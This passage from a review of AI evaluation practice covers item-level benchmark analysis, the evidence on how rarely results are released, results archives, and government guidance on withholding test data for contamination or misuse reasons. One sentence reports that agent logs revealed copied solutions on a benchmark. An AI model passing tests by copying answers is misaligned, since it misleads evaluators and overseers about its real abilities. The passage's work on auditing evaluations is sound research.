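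Much of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests, since a model that passed each one 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. The change in ranking is more informative. Kimi K2.5 scored lowest of the five models on ordinary grids, at 63.4%, while MiniMax M2.5 scored 72.9%. On the combined measure, Kimi scored 38.6% and MiniMax 20.6%, so someone who chose between them by the standard score could have picked the one with the weaker grasp of the rules. The researchers mostly used low reasoning settings, and more thinking time might raise the scores.

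Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new tasks for the same 16 concepts, each with ten test grids. They tested only models whose weights anyone can download, so the results don't cover the strongest commercial systems. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, averaged 63.5%. A model could get that average by solving every grid on 63.5% of the tasks and none on the rest, or by solving six or seven grids on every task. Qwen solved at least one grid on 93% of the tasks but all ten on only 23%, so it often had part of a rule or applied it unreliably. On 69% of the tasks, every grid was solved by at least one model, so flawed tasks don't explain this pattern.

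Qwen's accuracy was 83% on tasks about the centre of a grid and 33% on counting. In the earlier ConceptARC study, however, o3 solved 80% of the counting grids and beat the human average of 61%. The older tasks usually required the count as a separate bar, whereas the new ones require coloured bars or stripes drawn over the original picture, which Mondorf and colleagues suggest may be harder. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a score labelled "Count" also depends on how the solver has to give the answer.

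### Logs from AI agents

Researchers can inspect more of an agent's work than its final answer. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. More reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs.

Accuracy figures can establish that result but can't explain it. Kapoor and Stroebl published all the agents' logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of model calls, so other researchers can look for the reason without paying to repeat the runs. Logs like these revealed the copied solutions in the Frontier Science benchmark.

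### Rating what each question demands

José Hernández-Orallo, a co-author of the Science article, has since worked with a large group to have a language model do the laborious labelling that breakdowns require. Their paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), presents 18 scoring guides, each for one kind of demand a question can make. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it contains. A language model rates each question on every scale from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more.

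In a classic psychology puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The scale for amount of work accounts for a common way of making tests harder, which is to combine several easy questions into one. Ten easy sums marked as a single question need no more mathematical ability than one sum, but a model that gets each sum right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

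Zhou and colleagues rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on a set of scales, giving 289,944 ratings, and tested 15 language models on the questions. For each model, they plotted the success rate against the level of demand on each scale and derived an ability level from the curve. Comparing these levels with the demands of a new question helps predict whether the model will answer it correctly. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question needs a 4 on the second scale and the model has a 2. An average score, such as DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on a mathematics competition, can't support this kind of prediction because it doesn't take into account how hard the next question is.

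The group trained a small statistical model to predict success from the ratings. It outperformed predictors that used the text of the question, especially on tasks and benchmarks absent from its training data. This is the best support so far for the article's claim that detailed results help people anticipate failures. Zhou and colleagues go too far in calling their explanations "causal". A model may fail questions rated high for logic because of something else those questions share, and only an experiment that changes the logic alone could show whether logic is the cause.

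The ratings also showed that many benchmarks had too few questions at some levels of the ability they were supposed to measure, or also required other abilities. *Scales++* (2025) reused sixteen of the scales, with GPT-4o as the rater, to select smaller sets of questions that cost less to run.

### Finding faulty questions

With results from enough models, researchers can examine the questions themselves, even without labels. Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, built OpenEval for this purpose, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

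They borrowed two measures from educational testing. The difficulty index of a question is the average share of the available marks that models earn on it, so despite the name, a higher value means an easier question. Discrimination is the correlation, across models, between the score on that question and the total score on all the others. It is close to 1 if strong models get the question right and weak ones get it wrong. A value near zero means that success on the question has little to do with success on the rest of the test, and a negative value means that models that do well on the question tend to do worse on the rest. In either case, the question may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

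Jiang and colleagues applied both measures to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and to MMLU-Pro, a version meant to be harder and cleaner. A smaller share of MMLU-Pro's questions had low discrimination, as its designers intended, but many had become easy for models released after June 2024. The comparison is imperfect because the results for the two tests came from different sets of models.

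Low discrimination is a reason to inspect a question rather than delete it, because a sound question about a rare but important skill will also correlate weakly with the rest of the test. Automatically removing such questions would make a benchmark more uniform and exclude some of the unusual cases that Burnell and colleagues want included.

The most striking result concerns bAbI Task 15, a test of simple deduction. A typical question says that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. Answering only requires applying the general statement to Emily, so the choice of animal should make no difference. Jiang and colleagues used factor analysis to look for groups of questions that the same models tend to get right, then sorted the questions into three clusters.

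| Group of questions | Answer is "wolf" | Answer is "cat" | Answer is "mouse" | Answer is "sheep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | 6 | 221 | 225 | 0 |
| Second cluster | 326 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Third cluster | 0 | 0 | 0 | 240 |

The clusters follow the answer word almost perfectly. A likely explanation is that some models favour particular animals. A model that tends to say "wolf", because wolves are frightening, gets the wolf questions right without deducing anything. The task would then partly measure a preference for certain words. The pattern does not prove this explanation, but repeating the test with invented animal names would help check it. The pattern appears only when many models answer the same questions, so nobody could have spotted it in an average or in one model's results.

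In MMLU-Pro, the groups of questions cut across school subjects. Questions within physics or psychology differed widely, and the four main groups looked more like kinds of thinking, such as multi-step calculation and recall. These descriptions are tentative, since GPT-5 drafted them and the researchers revised them. Still, a table of scores by subject, the obvious breakdown for such a test, may miss the main differences between models.

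### What averages can do on their own

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) makes a good case for averages too. The team, from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, wanted to follow AI progress over many years. Individual benchmarks are poor for this because old ones become too easy and new ones are too hard for every older model. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 average scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark.

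Their method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, then finds the values that best fit the known scores with this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, the formula predicts 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, provided that other models' results link their tests.

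The resulting scale explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of a separate measure, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete. Single benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%. Ho and colleagues also used the scale to estimate that the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. For forecasters and policymakers who want to know how fast the field is moving, this estimate is more useful than detailed breakdowns of results.

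A single overall capability score is much less useful for choosing a model for a particular job. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. Ho and colleagues accept that one number cannot fully describe a model.

Ho and colleagues also describe a technical problem caused by the lack of item-level data. If somebody splits a benchmark into two similar halves, the method counts them as two benchmarks and in effect doubles their weight, even though the answers are the same. Analysing individual questions could avoid this. They used averages because they lacked question-level results for many benchmarks and wanted to cover a wide range of tasks. They recommend collecting those results and adapting the method to use them.

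## How much evaluation data is released, and why some is withheld

Burnell and colleagues claim that testers rarely release detailed results. They support this with one statistic, that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues report their results in full. The statistic checks out, but it covers papers from 2013 to 2016 and measures something slightly looser than full reporting.

### Where the 4% comes from

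In *State of the Art*, Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018) asked whether AI researchers document their experiments well enough for others to repeat them. They took 400 papers from two large conferences, 100 each from IJCAI 2013 and 2016 and AAAI 2014 and 2016. Of these, 325 reported experiments. Gundersen and Kjensmo recorded whether each one gave sixteen kinds of information, including source code, test data and results.

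They defined results as the actual output of an experiment, such as the classes a system assigned or the decisions it made, so a table of average scores did not count. Their paper shows the percentages only in a chart, but Kjensmo (2017) reports in *Research method in AI*, the master's thesis behind the survey, that 12 of the 325 papers (3.7%) had open results.

Kjensmo allowed 10 to 12 minutes per paper to open any supplementary material it mentioned and note whether results were there. This check did not establish that the files covered every system and every instance, and Kjensmo observed that code repositories often contain example results. Fewer than 12 papers may therefore have met the standard that Burnell and colleagues have in mind. However, the survey would have missed results that authors posted without mentioning them in the paper.

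With a random sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 6%. The sample was not quite random, because 58 of the IJCAI 2013 papers came from an earlier study of a single conference track. Ten of the 12 papers appeared in 2016. That might have been the start of an improvement, but the numbers are too small to tell, and eight of the ten came from one meeting.

About 30% of the experimental papers used test data that anyone could obtain, mostly because they relied on public datasets. Outsiders could therefore get the questions far more often than the answers. The survey provides almost no evidence about companies, because only ten of the experimental papers came from industry alone. One of those ten released its results.

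Conferences can get researchers to share more by asking them to. Only 8% of the surveyed papers shared the code for their method. Gundersen later reported in the AAAI's online magazine that the share of submissions with code had risen to around 75% at two other conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, after they introduced a voluntary checklist. Code doesn't replace results, because an outsider still has to pay to run it, but the increase suggests Burnell and colleagues were right to put their hopes in reporting rules.

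### Archives of results since then

For each question in HELM, the language-model benchmark that the article praised, developers at Stanford University publish the prompt, the reference answers, the model's output and the score. This fuller release has allowed the team behind OpenEval, the archive that exposed the animal-word problem in bAbI, to start converting the files into its own format.

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, used the files to check HELM. They reran three models on fourteen of its benchmarks and compared their scores with the official ones, question by question. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed, and ordinary randomness in the models' answers could explain the rest. On a reasoning test, the official answers from a model called Pythia were all blank and scored zero, whereas the rerun produced real answers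 with low but non-zero scores. Anyone who saw only Pythia's official average would have concluded that the model was bad at reasoning, when part of the problem was the missing answers. On a third benchmark, no comparison was possible because the order of the data had changed, so the same settings selected different questions.

The archive that Batzner and colleagues built is also called Every Eval Ever. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 aggregate results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Contributors had collected these results from 31 reporting formats. Each entry can include a file of answers to individual questions, but this is optional.

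The archive keeps conflicting scores for the same model and test. Meta's LLaMA 65B, for instance, has scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The testers used different harnesses, the software that gives a model questions and marks its answers. One harness might compare the probabilities a model gives to the letters A to D, while another compares the probabilities of the full answers, and the model's top-ranked answer can differ between the two methods.

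Readers usually can't find the cause of such a discrepancy, because testers seldom record how they ran the test. When Batzner and colleagues gave the 31 formats equal weight, on average only 23% of entries included the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. On the same measure, 27% named the service that ran the model. When they gave every entry equal weight instead, 98% lacked that information.

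### What developers publish

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a public tool that uses the Every Eval Ever archive to flag what is missing from reported results. Across about 102,000 results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to rerun the test. Developers' own reports omitted the most settings. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark where both the developer and an outside tester had reported results, the outside testers supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers 0.0%.

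A result of exactly zero is somewhat suspicious, because developers may have described settings in the prose of a long report, where automated collection could miss them. The comparison still indicates what a reader can easily find. This matters more because only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of all the pairs, so for those pairs readers have no other score to compare with a developer's.

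Some developers document much more than others. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) designed *EvalCards* (a separate project from Evaluation Cards), a short summary sheet for evaluation results, and tried to fill it in for existing models. They could list a metric for all nine capability benchmarks for OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, but for only five of eleven for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. They also had no safety results to enter for the Qwen model.

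A large company can release results for individual questions, as Meta did when it launched Llama 3.1 in July 2024. It posted files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face with the prompts, the models' answers and the scores for those answers.

None of this work updates the 4% figure. Gundersen and Kjensmo began with a sample of papers and counted how many had released their results. Batzner and colleagues began with published scores, so their archive cannot show how many testers released nothing further. Reuel and colleagues measured whether reports include test settings, but a developer could list every setting and keep all the answers private, or release the answers without the settings. HELM and Llama 3.1 are single examples. For an update, someone would need to take a new random sample of papers and a list of company model releases, then look for the answer files behind each one.

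### Influence and independent agreement

Several of these projects draw on the Science article. Dhar and colleagues used it as one of seven starting points for a literature review, following citations backwards and forwards until they had 68 papers on evaluation reporting. They cite its complaint that results are often unavailable or lack context. However, their summary sheet has a row for each benchmark and no place for answers to individual questions, so they adopted the article's criticism more than its proposed solution. Batzner and colleagues cite the article when explaining why their archive accepts results for each question.

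*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, the position paper in which Jiang and colleagues introduced OpenEval, comes closest to the article's demand for raw results. Its 81 references do not include the article, and its case is based on the methods of educational testing. The two groups seem to have reached the same conclusion through different arguments, which supports the conclusion more than a citation would but is weaker evidence of the article's influence.

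### Official guidance

Governments have started to give advice on this, and they are more cautious than the article about publishing test material. ISED, Canada's federal innovation department, which houses the country's AI safety institute, published *What information should AI evaluators share?* as part of a series by an international network of government bodies that test AI. ISED recommends maximum transparency by default. At a minimum, it wants evaluators to explain the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. This minimum does not include answers to individual questions.

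ISED would withhold datasets with dangerous content (such as questions about weapons or cyberattacks), findings about how to defeat a model's safeguards, and a large share of ordinary test questions, to prevent contamination. It also suggests that the public would get enough detail to understand a result, while trusted bodies such as government testers could see more sensitive material and developers could receive full details of weaknesses in their own systems.

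American guidance is voluntary. NIST accepted public comments on the draft that accompanied *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2) until 31 March 2026. In their comments, researchers at Princeton University describe practices for choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

Under the safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, signatories commit to sending the EU's AI Office at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. The chapter covers signatories that offer a model with "systemic risk", the EU's category for the most capable general-purpose models. The samples go to the regulator, not the public. Five examples can show what a test is like and whether the marking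 is sensible, but they are of little use for finding rare failures. If a model fails on 5% of instances, five random samples will include no failures about 77% of the time.

### Reasons for withholding data

The objections to openness apply to different parts of the 2023 proposal, and none of them is a reason to publish only an average.

| Objection | Guidelines affected | What testers can still publish |
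|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Release of test questions and labels; release of outputs that give away the answers | Breakdowns, and a score and feature labels for each hidden question |
| Misuse | Release of dangerous questions, outputs and traces; breakdowns that show which attacks work | How they built and checked the test, harmless sample questions, general findings |
| Workload | All four, but especially the annotation of instances | Outputs and scores that the test has already produced |

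The article's own exceptions, for privacy and practical constraints, do not mention contamination or misuse.

#### Contamination

Jiang and colleagues argue that openness can help prevent contamination as well as cause it. If developers know which questions belong to a benchmark, they can remove them from their training data. Outsiders who can see a model's answers can also look for signs that it has memorised them. But filtering depends on developers being willing and able to remove the questions, and OpenAI's search of GPT-4's training data missed near-copies. ISED adds that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones and train on those. It concludes that only withholding a large proportion of the questions will reduce the risk substantially.

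The objection is much weaker when the questions are already public. A company that reports a score on MMLU, for example, has little reason to withhold its model's answers for fear of revealing the test.

For new tests, Jiang and colleagues propose three safeguards. The first is to keep some questions hidden and compare a model's scores on the public and hidden parts. If the two parts are equally difficult, a much higher score on the public part suggests contamination. The hidden part must be fairly large for this to work. Suppose a model that wasn't trained on any of the questions gets 90% of them right. If testers hide 100 of 1,000 questions at random, luck alone can produce a gap of 6 points between the two scores. If they hide 500, the gap from luck falls to about 4 points.

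ISED thinks impartial outside organisations are well suited to keeping questions hidden. NIST has begun something similar with AITE, a programme that tests models on unseen data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme will focus first on models that handle both images and text.

Test makers who keep questions secret to protect a test from contamination can still publish data about each question. A file could give its code number, the model's score and labels for its features, such as the kind of reasoning it requires. Outsiders could then break down the results without reading the questions. But they could use only the features that somebody had thought to label, and nobody would have labelled the source tags in the horse photographs. Secrecy also makes faults in the test itself harder to find, because outsiders couldn't spot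 a wrong answer key.

The second safeguard, delayed release, reduces this drawback. Testers could publish the questions after a fixed period, such as one round of evaluations, and replace them with new ones. Outsiders could eventually check everything, though perhaps only after developers had replaced the models concerned. The third safeguard is vetted access, which requires researchers to register, agree to terms of use and, if necessary, prove who they are. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established how well these arrangements work for the kind of archive they propose.

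#### Misuse

A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain questions and correct answers that would be useful to an attacker. The full trace of a successful jailbreak, an attempt to get a model to break its safety rules, amounts to instructions for repeating it. A breakdown showing which methods of attack succeed most often could also cause harm, so misuse, unlike contamination, can be a reason to withhold some breakdowns as well as raw data.

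Vetted access is the most relevant of the three safeguards for this problem. If testers hid half of the questions, the published half would still be dangerous. Delay helps only if the danger passes, as it may when a developer fixes a particular weakness, but weapons instructions would still be dangerous a year later. ISED would limit dangerous datasets to carefully checked recipients with a legitimate need, and would give everyone else an account of how the testers created and validated the data, possibly with artificial examples.

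Testers could use safety as an excuse to conceal embarrassing results. ISED's request that evaluators disclose their ties to the developer would help readers judge this, but readers would still have to trust that the decision to withhold was justified. A sensible limit is to withhold only material that is itself dangerous, so a developer whose model gives dangerous answers in a chemistry test would still release its results on school mathematics.

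#### Workload

Burnell and colleagues admit that labelling instances is laborious. Jiang and colleagues respond to the same complaint about releasing raw results by pointing out that testers already have all the model's answers when the test ends. Releasing them means converting, checking and uploading the data, but not running the model again. Shared software reduces the work further, and Batzner and colleagues supply converters for three widely used harnesses, including HELM's.

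Failing to share evaluation data is also expensive, but other people bear the cost. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that repeating the runs already in their archive would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The estimate excludes tests of agents, repeated runs and human marking, which would raise it considerably.

Releasing data is worthwhile for the field as a whole, but not necessarily for the individual tester, who does the work while others save the money. Reuel and colleagues observe that researchers have generally not adopted reporting schemes that require them to fill in new forms by hand, so they built a tool that extracts information automatically. Jiang and colleagues note that a single release takes modest effort, while an archive has continuing costs for storage, corrections and people to coordinate contributions. They hope that contributors will join because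 they can use everyone else's data in return, but accept that the archive will need sustained funding.
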